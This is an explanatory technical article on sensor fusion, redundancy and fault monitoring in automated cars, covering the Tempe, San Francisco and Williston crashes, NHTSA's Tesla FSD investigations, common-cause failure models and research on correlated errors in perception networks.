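The response failed as well. Uber had added a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre because earlier software had raised too many false alarms. The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact. When the delay ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Hard braking from the start of the delay would have cut the speed at impact to about 17 miles an hour, ignoring the time that brakes take to build up pressure.

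Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The operator had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. It told the NTSB that in a simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is the company's own result, but it suggests the existing sensors had provided enough information.

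### San Francisco: a collision misread

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Exponent found that the software had lost track of the pedestrian's location and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over after a minor side impact clears the road for other traffic, but this taxi needed to stay where it was because a person was under it.

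A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

The taxi finally stopped because its wheel-speed readings differed. The woman's body was obstructing the left rear wheel, so its speed no longer matched that of the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a vehicle fault. The readings were correct and comparing them was useful, although the software did not identify a person as the cause. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision.

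The three crashes compare as follows:

| Crash | Sensing | Combining the evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | No recorded detection of the truck | Required agreement between camera and radar, but no record of a conflict | No warning or braking |
| Tempe | Radar and lidar detected the pedestrian more than 5 seconds ahead | Lost her movement history at each reclassification | Delayed, then failed to brake hard |
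| San Francisco | A camera showed the pedestrian's legs | Misjudged her position and the type of collision | Pulled over instead of staying still |

Only Williston clearly involved a failure to detect the hazard. Removing a sensor would not have solved the problem at Tempe, because the classification kept changing even when it was based on lidar alone. A camera-only car can make the same mistake if it discards an object's history whenever it reclassifies the object.

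### The case for cameras alone

In August 2025 Musk argued on the social network X that lidar and radar make cars less safe. If they disagree with the cameras, he asked, "which one wins?" He said Tesla had turned off its cars' radars to improve safety.

The argument for fewer sensors is stronger than it may first appear. A car needs cameras to read traffic lights and signs, even if it has other sensors. Adding radar can therefore improve safety only by changing what the car would have done with cameras alone, and each change may prevent a mistake or cause one. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions the radar reports an obstacle that the cameras do not detect, and that the obstacle is real on 50 of them. Always following the radar would avoid 50 obstacles but cause 950 needless stops, some of which might lead to rear-end collisions. To benefit from the radar, the software has to recognise the 50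 correct warnings, and its designers may not make it do that well.

Tesla had encountered this problem in practice. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, who then led its AI work, described a car slowing down for a bridge. The radar measured height poorly, so its data did not show whether a stationary echo came from the bridge or from a vehicle underneath. Extra sensors also need calibration and take up computing power and engineers' time that a company could use to improve its cameras.

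Results from trained networks support part of the argument for fewer sensors. In night tests by Mohan and colleagues, adding a camera made three of four lidar networks worse. A poor radar might do the same to a network that relies on cameras.

Defenders of camera-only driving often add that people drive using their eyes. This shows that vision can be enough to drive as well as a person does, but not that a particular set of cameras and software can match human vision, or that a car should settle for human performance in fog.

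### What a conflict is worth

Removing the radar removes the conflict but leaves any error in the camera's estimate. Suppose a lorry is 40 metres ahead, but low sun leads the camera software to place it at 80. A radar reading of 40 would show that something was wrong, and the car could slow down while it collected more evidence, without first deciding which sensor to believe. With cameras alone, the car has only the 80-metre estimate and no radar reading to reveal the error.

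A car with cameras and radar can always ignore the radar, so the best possible rule for using both can't be worse than the best rule for using cameras alone. Musk's claim therefore has to be about the rules that engineers actually write or that networks actually learn. He could be right about a given system, since a learned network can get worse when it is given another input. Wang and colleagues' video network, for example, became less accurate when it also received sound.

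Another flaw in the argument is that radar and lidar have different weaknesses. Older car radars measure height poorly, so a car using one may mistake a bridge for a lorry. Lidar measures three-dimensional shape, which is usually enough to tell them apart in clear weather. A car can therefore give radar more weight in fog, for instance, and rely on lidar for height on a clear day. Musk also claimed that the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, could not use highways because their sensors conflicted. Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides three months later.

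The question that matters is then how often real arbitration rules choose the wrong sensor, and how much better they could be.

### Crashes caused by the fusion step

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, set out to find crashes that happened because the software used a wrong reading when another sensor had a correct one. They tested Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system in use on ordinary cars, in the CARLA simulator. The version they used is now several years old, but its rule for combining camera and radar is easy to follow:

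1. If the car is moving slowly and the radar shows a vehicle close ahead, use the radar reading.
2. Otherwise, check the camera's confidence that there is a vehicle ahead. If it is not above 50 per cent, assume that there is none.
3. If it is above 50 per cent, look for a radar reading that matches the camera's estimate and use that. If none matches, use the camera's estimate.

The radar could therefore refine the position of a vehicle the camera had found but, except at low speed, could not add one the camera had missed. In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in from the right. The cyclist was 2.9 metres away and the radar measured 3.9, but the camera's confidence score was too low, so the software treated the road as clear and the car accelerated into the cyclist. In another, a car blocked the road after a collision, and the camera's confidence score for it was 49.9 per cent.

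In a third crash, a match between the camera and radar misled Openpilot. The camera overestimated the distance to the car ahead. A vehicle in the next lane happened to be at about the estimated distance, so Openpilot used the radar reading for that vehicle instead of the accurate one for the car ahead. It slowed down too late.

Such crashes are rare in random simulations, so Zhong and colleagues used a search modelled on evolution. The program varied the weather, the light, and the speeds and lane changes of six other vehicles in each scene. It favoured scenes in which the car came close to a collision while one sensor was accurate and the fused estimate was not, then combined and altered those scenes to produce new ones. Each search typically ran 500 simulations.

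A crash in such a scene might still have another cause, such as slow brakes. The researchers therefore replayed each crash, replacing only the fusion rule with an ideal one that always picked the reading closest to the truth. If the car no longer crashed, they attributed the original crash to fusion. They found more than 150 such cases across Openpilot's own rule and one based on a Kalman filter.

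They then wrote a revised rule that let the radar contribute without the camera's approval and tracked vehicles moving towards the car's lane. It avoided at least half the crashes in each setting:

| Road | Original fusion rule | Distinct fusion crashes | Avoided with the revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight local road | Openpilot | 52 | 43 |
| Straight local road | Kalman filter | 26 | 14 |
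| Curved highway | Openpilot | 78 | 67 |
| Curved highway | Kalman filter | 26 | 13 |

In total, the revised rule avoided 137 of 182 crashes with the same sensors, which is good evidence that better arbitration can help. But the researchers designed the rule after studying these failures and tested it only on crashes they had already found. They did not measure how many new crashes or false stops it might cause elsewhere. A car could not use the ideal rule, because it requires the true position of every vehicle.

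The study supports Musk's point that choosing between sensors can go wrong. It gives little support to his remedy, because the camera was usually at fault in the crashes it describes in detail. Without radar, the car would still have failed to detect the cyclist. Zhong and colleagues also warn against simply giving radar priority. If the software always followed the nearest radar echo, a slow vehicle in the next lane could keep the car from ever overtaking it.

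The counts can't show how common fusion crashes are on the road, because the search was designed to find them. The researchers also didn't run a camera-only version for comparison.

### When the cameras do not recognise that they are blinded

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that perceives the road with cameras alone and requires the driver to supervise it. When Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras could not see well enough. NHTSA has been investigating whether that software works.

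On 18 March 2026, NHTSA issued two notices titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The first closed a preliminary inquiry that had begun in October 2024, and the second opened an engineering analysis, the next stage of a defect investigation. The analysis, EA26002, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents that NHTSA planned to examine.

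NHTSA found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Blinding of this kind is partly a silent fault, because the cameras keep sending images and the software must determine from those images whether they are good enough. A radar could provide independent evidence by detecting a vehicle that the camera system missed, provided the software did not discard the echo. NHTSA has not established that radar would have prevented any of these crashes.

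Tesla began developing an update to the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla claimed in April 2025 that direct photon counting, its new way of processing raw camera data, eliminates the loss of performance from glare.

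In July 2026 the agency asked for much more evidence. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 numbered requests. Among other things it asks for:

- the distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- all material related to a Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us"
- the reasons for a change in 2024 that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime
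- any trade-offs that Tesla observed when it reduced false braking in poor visibility

NHTSA considers the "Radar Saves Us" document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but the request does not describe the document's contents. The document could be about crashes that radar would have prevented, a proposal that Tesla rejected for good reasons, or something else.

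NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline from 12 August to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about that document and false braking. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way after a crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026. A Tesla had entered a closed section of freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was on or that poor visibility contributed.

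### Braking for nothing

If Musk is right, removing radar should reduce false alarms. NHTSA's inquiry into unexpected braking is relevant to this claim but does not settle it. The agency opened the inquiry in February 2022, after 354 owners complained that their 2021 or 2022 Model 3 or Model Y braked without reason. It covered about 416,000 cars, some with radar and some without, because Tesla stopped fitting radar to these models during the 2021 model year.

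Drivers of these cars continued to report false braking after Tesla started removing radar. The complaints do not show whether it became more or less common, because their number also depends on how many cars are on the road and how much publicity the problem gets. NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2026. Closing an investigation is not a finding that a car has no defect, as NHTSA noted when it closed the one into the Williston crash. The closure is even weaker evidence about whether cameras alone are better than cameras with radar.

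The braking inquiry and EA26002 concern opposite errors. If a car's software requires stronger evidence before braking, the car will stop for fewer shadows but miss more obstacles. This tradeoff also applies to camera-only cars, because their software still needs a threshold for braking. Tesla could therefore have reduced complaints about false braking by making its cars slower to react to real hazards. The counts of both kinds of error that NHTSA has requested would help show whether it did.

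### Why fleet comparisons do not isolate the sensors

Waymo offers an obvious comparison with Tesla. It said in 2024 that its sixth-generation vehicle would carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo's researchers studied 56.7 million miles of driverless travel up to January 2025 and reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. That is evidence about Waymo's whole system, and it comes from the company itself. It can't show how much of the difference is due to lidar and radar, because the system differs from Tesla's in several other ways:

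| | Waymo's driverless service | Tesla's FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Person responsible for driving | None in the car | A driver who must watch and take over |
| Where it operates | Chosen areas that Waymo has mapped in detail | Wherever owners choose to use it |
| Who maintains the car | Waymo | Mostly the owner |

The human driver complicates the comparison most. An alert driver prevents some crashes that the software would have caused, so a low crash rate with FSD on may reflect good supervision. Drivers may also switch the system off in bad weather, which would leave it driving in easier conditions.

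Tesla's own driverless taxis would make a fairer comparison, but the fleet is small. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a notice about a petition concerning these taxis, estimates that there were about 1,000 in October 2026. Zhong and colleagues cite a calculation that a system needs to drive more than 11 billion miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is 20 per cent safer than an average human driver. If each taxi drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would need about 220 years. The calculation is based on deaths, which are rare. Researchers can compare less serious crashes much sooner, but then differences in what each company counts as a crash matter more.

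Comparing one company's cars before and after a change avoids some of these problems, but not all. In its Williston inquiry, NHTSA calculated that airbag-deployment crashes per mile fell by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. This figure does not measure the effect of using Autosteer, because it included all miles driven after installation, whether or not anyone was using Autopilot. Also, only about a third of the cars had driven any miles before installation, so the two rates came from partly different groups of cars and drivers.

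The nine crashes in EA26002 can't be turned into a rate either. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The 3.2 million vehicles include many whose owners rarely or never use FSD. Calculating a useful rate would require the miles FSD drove in glare, fog and dust, with and without radar.

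A direct test would use identical cars with working radar, let the software use the radar in a randomly chosen half, and compare crashes, near misses and false braking in similar conditions. The software for each group would need equally careful development, because unplugging the radar from a system designed around it would make cameras look worse than they are. Tesla's removal of radar in 2021 came closer to such a test than any comparison with Waymo could, although newer cars and software updates make the result harder to interpret. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its validation work on poor visibility from before and after that change, along with any comparisons it made between versions.

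## How much confidence does agreement between sensors deserve?

Two sensors that both report an empty road are better evidence than one, but how much better depends on how often both miss the same obstacle. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. If 5 per cent of each sensor's misses have a cause that also makes the other miss, both miss about 51 times in a million.

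### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers call this calculation the *beta-factor model*. Each channel fails with probability *p*. A fraction β of its failures come from a shared cause that disables every channel at once, and the rest occur independently. The probability that all *n* channels fail together is

*P* = β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the shared term is 50 in a million, and the independent term for two channels is 0.9 in a million. Adding a third channel with the same shared cause removes almost all of the 0.9 but leaves the 50. If the failures were fully independent, the third channel would cut joint failures from one in a million to one in a billion. When the channels share a cause, reducing β from 5 to 1 per cent helps far more than adding a third channel, because it lowers the two-channel total from about 51 to about 11 in a million.

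In the model, when the camera misses a pedestrian, the lidar misses the same one about 1 time in 20, although its overall miss rate is 1 in 1,000.

The formula is simpler than most real systems. A shared cause may disable only two of three channels, and β may be near zero on a clear day and near one in a snowstorm. A sensor's data sheet can't provide β, so engineers estimate it from the records of similar equipment or from checklists that score how well a design separates its channels.

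### What channels can share

| Shared cause | How it can affect a camera and a lidar together |
|---|---|
| Weather | Fog or snow weakens the light that both depend on |
| Power | One electrical fault switches off both |
| Timing | A wrong common clock puts the wrong time on every reading |
| Calibration | A wrong reference point shifts both sensors' positions on the map |
| Maintenance | A technician makes the same mistake on both |
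| Common software | A fault in the operating system freezes or delays both data streams |
| Training data and labels | Annotators never marked people lying on the road, so neither network learned to detect them |
| Deliberately made object | Its shape and surface mislead both |

Using sensors of different modalities protects mainly against causes of failure that depend on how a sensor works, such as darkness. It does not protect against the failure of a fuse that the sensors share. Installing more probes of the same kind on Air France 447 would not have been enough either, because ice affected several at once.

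Software that gives more weight to the better sensor cannot remove every shared fault. Possenti and colleagues note that such software can't correct the offsets from a calibration fault unless something monitors the calibration. An attacker can also deceive different kinds of sensors at once. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a 2021 security study of objects that neither a camera nor a lidar detects.

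### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Redundant programs can share design mistakes because two programmers may misunderstand the same thing. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that parts that wear out physically tend to fail independently, but that software may not.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a direct test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference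 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' mathematics. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. When checking whether three points lay on a line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared ones appeared at both universities.

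In the published counts, an average program failed about 700 times in the million cases, and a randomly chosen pair failed together about 13 times. Adding a second program therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 54. That is a large benefit, but the factor would have been about 1,900 if the programs had failed independently.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result applied to one small program and might not extend to others. They also wrote that multi-version programming was less reliable than the theory predicted, but not useless. Some of the method's advocates attacked the experiment, and the researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. Interest in the method has revived because language models make extra versions cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*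 (2026). Lower cost does not establish that those versions fail independently.

### Do trained networks make the same mistakes?

Trained networks can share faults even when they share no code, because they may learn from the same examples. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects and measured the correlation between the two networks' errors. For two channels with small, equal failure rates, this correlation has almost the same role as β in the beta-factor formula.

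The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation for letters from about 0.71 to 0.58, while changing the network's design or its starting weights made almost no difference. In a further experiment, networks that saw three-dimensional digits from different directions had errors that were less correlated but still not independent. The networks were wrong on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the images, so these correlations should not be used as β for a car. The experiments do show that training two networks separately is not enough to make their errors independent.

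Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested more realistic detectors on images from a simulated car. One network's errors, counting both missed objects and false detections, made up 19.4 per cent of the objects and detections in an average image. Errors shared by two networks of different designs made up 9.6 per cent, and errors shared by five networks, which no vote among them could correct, still made up 4.4 per cent. If the five had erred independently, each at the first network's rate, the shared errors would have made up about 0.03 per cent.

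Two closely related networks, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, shared 14.5 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent for the less similar FCOS and SSD. Running one network on five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres either side of the centre, left 9.7 per cent, about twice as much as running five networks on one camera. For this task, a different network was a better backup than another camera in nearly the same place.

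All of those networks used camera images. Cao and colleagues provide evidence across modalities, because they ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes. Their counts give the following percentages, with the "if independent" column obtained by multiplying the two miss rates:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
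|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7 | 15.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5 | 31.0 | 13.2 | 19.7 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1 | 42.9 | 26.6 | 35.2 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1 | 62.1 | 47.9 | 58.3 |
| All distances | 53.6 | 39.8 | 21.3 | 31.2 |

Distance explains part of the overall excess, because a faraway object is hard for both sensors. But the excess remains within every distance band and is proportionally largest close to the car. Objects hidden behind others probably account for some of it, since a parked van blocks the view from both a camera and a lidar.

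These miss rates are much higher than those of a working car. The test included partly hidden objects, scored each frame separately, and counted a badly placed box as a miss. It did not sort the objects by weather, so it can't show how much fog or rain adds to the shared misses. A safety calculation needs to know how strongly errors are correlated when each channel fails only once in thousands of hours, and none of these experiments measure that.

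### Can a carmaker multiply the failure rates?

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, bases its case for safety on separate channels. Its *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. The production car combines both systems. In *AV safety demands true redundancy*, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same time.

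Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, gives the numbers. He worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. Suppose each system has a dangerous sensing failure once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Weast estimates that a human driver causes an injury crash about once in 50,000 hours, so the car would be 2,000 times safer. (He writes 10,000, but his own figures give 2,000.)

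The multiplication depends on several assumptions:

- Failures of the two systems are independent.
- Each system can handle every relevant hazard without the other.
- The car follows the system that is right when they disagree.
- The software that combines them adds no dangerous failures of its own.

A small departure from independence changes the result drastically. If 5 per cent of failures have a shared cause, the systems fail together about once in 200,000 hours, which is still a quarter as often as Weast's human driver crashes. His goal of one failure in 10 million hours would require β to be at most about 0.09 per cent, so fewer than one in 1,000 of the camera system's failures could have a cause that also affects the radar and lidar.

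Mobileye's earlier technical paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), allows for mild dependence between channels. The probability of a joint failure may be up to *c* times the product of the separate probabilities, where *c* is a constant. But if β is fixed, the necessary *c* grows as the channels improve. With β at 5 per cent, *c* has to be about 50 when each channel fails once in 1,000 hours and about 500 when each fails once in 10,000.

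The third assumption also has a drawback. If the car brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it hits something only when both miss it, but it also brakes for either system's false alarms. Weast replies that false braking is uncomfortable but causes no crash as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance, but, as he says elsewhere in the paper, real drivers often follow too closely.

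A critic quoted in MacSurfer's *Car safety* objects that somebody has to demonstrate Mobileye's assumptions in practice. In the same article, Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, argues that combining systems multiplies the ways they can fail. The software that merges them may also contain faults.

Mobileye's design does address one important shared weakness, the tendency of a fused network to depend on both its sensors. Each of Mobileye's systems has to be able to drive without the other, which is a good reason to expect a lower β than in such a network, but not a measurement of β. When Mobileye introduced a car with both systems, it said only that the combination was "believed to deliver" a longer time between failures.

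### How much driving would show it?

According to Mobileye, separate systems can reduce the driving data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands. The reduction comes from testing each system against a modest target instead of the whole car against a very strict one.

Suppose the true failure rate is *p* per hour. The probability of driving *N* hours without a failure is about *e*^(−*pN*). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *p*, testers need that probability to be no more than 0.05, so

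*N* = −ln(0.05)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 cars driving day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340 years |

One failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. Weast points out that changing the software strictly means starting the test again, and a fleet cannot go decades without an update.

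Testing each channel for 30,000 hours would be practical, but it wouldn't prove that the channels fail independently. To show that β is below 0.1 per cent by checking whether the lidar also failed each time the camera did, testers would need to observe about 3,000 camera failures with no simultaneous lidar failure. If the camera fails once in 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours, the same as the table gives for testing the complete system against a rate of 1 in 10 million. Gottschalk and colleagues derive that, in general, proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

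Butler and Finelli at NASA had reached a similar conclusion about multi-version software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that no experiment can justify assuming that the versions fail independently at extremely low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

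Engineers can still learn a lot by looking for shared failures where they expect them, such as by driving in fog, freezing the clock or cutting the power to one branch of the wiring. These tests produce failures much faster than ordinary driving. They can reveal large shared causes and show whether a repair works, but they can't rule out a cause that nobody thought of. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) recommends analysing whether channels are independent before splitting a safety target between them. If the channels are dependent, the statistical model has to include that dependence, for example by letting the error rate vary between situations.

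### Counting redundancy hazard by hazard

A single failure rate for each sensor also hides Weast's second assumption, that either system can handle every hazard alone. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that redundancy depends on direction as well as on the task and the conditions, because coverage can be sufficient for the car as a whole but missing on one side.

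This suggests a simple method for partial redundancy:

1. Choose a hazard and the conditions, including the car's speed and the direction from which the hazard comes.
2. List the channels that can observe the hazard in those conditions, far enough away for the car to respond.
3. Strike out channels that the same cause could disable together.
4. Claim credit only for the channels that remain.

A car travelling at 15 metres per second that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres to stop. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a lidar return from a pedestrian 24 metres away has about 2.5 per cent of its clear-air strength, according to the fog formula in Possenti and colleagues' toolkit.

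| Channel | Can it observe the pedestrian at 24 metres? | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Perhaps, with very low contrast | None, because fog impairs it together with the lidar |
| Lidar | Perhaps, from a very weak return | None, for the same reason |
| Radar | Usually, although a person reflects less than a car | One channel |
| Stored map | No | None |

Of the car's three sensing modalities, only radar should count toward the estimate in fog. The car's chance of missing the pedestrian is therefore the radar's miss rate in fog, not multiplied by the miss rates of the other two.

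Fog can account for most missed pedestrians even if it is rare. Suppose the sensors together miss one pedestrian in a million in clear air, while the radar alone misses one in 100 in fog. If 1 per cent of encounters happen in fog, the car misses about 101 pedestrians per million encounters, 100 of them in fog. Testing only in clear weather would make the miss rate look about a hundred times lower than it is.

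The list depends on the car's speed. At 5 metres per second, the same car stops in about 4 metres. At that distance, a lidar return keeps about half its strength and the camera's view is much clearer. Driving slowly can therefore restore some of the redundancy that fog removed, although an engineer would have to test how much.

A red traffic light gives a different list:

| Channel | Can it observe that the light is red? | Credit |
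|---|---|---|
| Main camera | Yes | One channel |
| Second camera with the same software | Yes | Against mud or a broken cable on one camera, but not against low sun or a shared training error |
| Radar and lidar | No | None |
| Stored map | No, but it shows where a light should be | Only for noticing that the cameras have failed to find a light |
| Radio message from the signal | Yes, where a city has installed it | A separate channel, if it does not depend on the cameras |

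If the cameras all misread a red light as green, nothing else on the car can correct the error without the radio message. If the cameras miss a light that the map shows, the car can still treat it as red. Multiplying the failure rates of a camera system and a radar-lidar system may be reasonable for some obstacles, but radar and lidar can't read the colour of a traffic light, so there is no second failure rate to multiply by.

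The method depends on the engineer's list of shared causes, which may be incomplete. It may also be too strict, since a lidar in light fog still provides some information. Engineers can give such a sensor partial credit once they have measured how often it detects what the others miss in the same conditions.

### What safety rules require

Rules for large passenger aircraft in Europe and the United States, numbered 25.1309 in both, require that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and that no single failure cause it. Official guidance interprets "extremely improbable" as about one in a billion flight hours. Besides multiplying small probabilities, designers have to look for events that defeat several channels together. The industry's standard methods cover equipment installed close together, outside events such as fires and bird strikes, and errors of design, manufacture or maintenance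 shared by supposedly separate parts. Aviation authorities do not let manufacturers assign a failure rate to software. Instead, they require more rigorous development when a failure would have more serious consequences.

The car industry's main standard for electrical and electronic faults, ISO 26262, lets designers split a strict safety requirement between two channels and develop each one to a lower level. To do this, they must show that the channels are sufficiently independent, with an analysis that covers failures with a common cause and failures that spread from one channel to the other. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers sensors and software that work as designed but are inadequate for a situation, such as a camera system that does not recognise the side of a trailer. Neither standard sets a numerical limit on how strongly the errors of two trained networks may be correlated.

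The aviation rule against single failures applies only to failures that designers rate as catastrophic. Boeing had rated a false MCAS command on the 737 MAX as less severe, so the rule did not prevent MCAS from relying on one angle-of-attack vane.

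## How can a system detect a conflict while running and respond safely?

Engineers can't find every shared fault in advance, so a running system also needs *monitors*, programs that check for signs that a reading or an estimate is wrong. A monitor improves safety only if the system has a sound rule for acting on its alarms and a response that is safer than continuing normal operation.

### What monitors check and what they miss

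| Comparison | Faults it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One channel on its own | Missing, late or frozen data; a dirty lens | Plausible but wrong readings, such as a constant bias |
| One channel with another | Misalignment; bias or drift in one channel | Faults that mislead both; anything that only one of them measures |
| A reading with a physical model or a map | Impossible jumps and speeds; a wrong position | Slow drift; errors that the model or map shares |
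| The input with the training data | Unfamiliar objects, poses or weather | Wrong data that look familiar |

Possenti and colleagues match the monitor to the cause of the fault. They recommend checks on time stamps and frame order for software faults, health indicators for each modality for hardware faults and bad weather, and comparisons between modalities for calibration faults. A monitor also needs a memory long enough to catch intermittent faults. If a loose connector fails for a tenth of a second every minute, most individual checks will miss it, so the monitor has to count failures over several minutes.

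Checking even one channel can take much of the available time. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for false objects that mirrors create in lidar data. Without the monitor, the tracker in Autoware, an open-source driving system, reported a phantom car in six test drives at 30 kilometres an hour. A lidar running at 10 scans a second leaves 100 milliseconds for each scan. On a server processor, the monitor finished within that limit for 72 per cent of scans with one processing thread and 99.5 per cent with eight.

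Missed objects are harder to catch. A detector's confidence scores are of little use, because an object that it misses may leave no detection to score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, instead monitored the numbers inside a lidar detector. Their program summarises these over four frames and estimates whether the detector has just missed a road user in the corridor ahead. They tested it on 6,019 frames, of which 918 contained a miss:

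| Share of frames with a miss that it caught | False alarms in the other frames |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 80 per cent setting, the monitor would raise about 730 correct alarms and 2,560 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in four is real. Using four frames instead of one helped only slightly, cutting false alarms at the 95 per cent setting from 82 to 76 per cent. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as additional evidence that takes little computation, not as an alarm that could stop a car on its own.

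A system can sometimes use a physical model to detect a fault without a second view of the object. If a car approaches a parked lorry at 15 metres per second, the distance should fall by 1.5 metres every tenth of a second. If the camera's estimate jumps from 40 to 80 metres in that time, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong. A map allows similar checks, since a lidar should detect a known building where the map places it, but roadworks can make correct readings look wrong.

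A monitor for unfamiliar input learns what ordinary data look like and measures how far new data depart from that. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a car park with a person lying in the car's path. The training data contained no one in that position. The monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the detector on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer reacted. This was a demonstration and did not measure miss or false-alarm rates. Because such a monitor detects only novelty, it could miss an error that produces ordinary-looking data, such as a frozen picture of an empty road.

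### Turning disagreement into a number

To compare two channels, software needs a scale that separates normal differences from conflicts. Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, convert a difference in depth into a weight:

*w* = (|*d* − *l*| − τ₁)/(τ₂ − τ₁), limited to values between 0 and 1.

Here *d* is the camera's distance to an obstacle, *l* is the lidar's distance after conversion to the camera's scale, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the lower and upper thresholds. (The full formula also raises *w* to a power that sets how sharply it increases.) With thresholds of 0.2 and 1 metre, a gap of 0.1 metres gives a weight of 0, a gap of 0.6 gives 0.5, and any gap above 1 metre gives 1. The software then calculates

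distance used = (1 − *w*)*d* + *w* × repaired distance.

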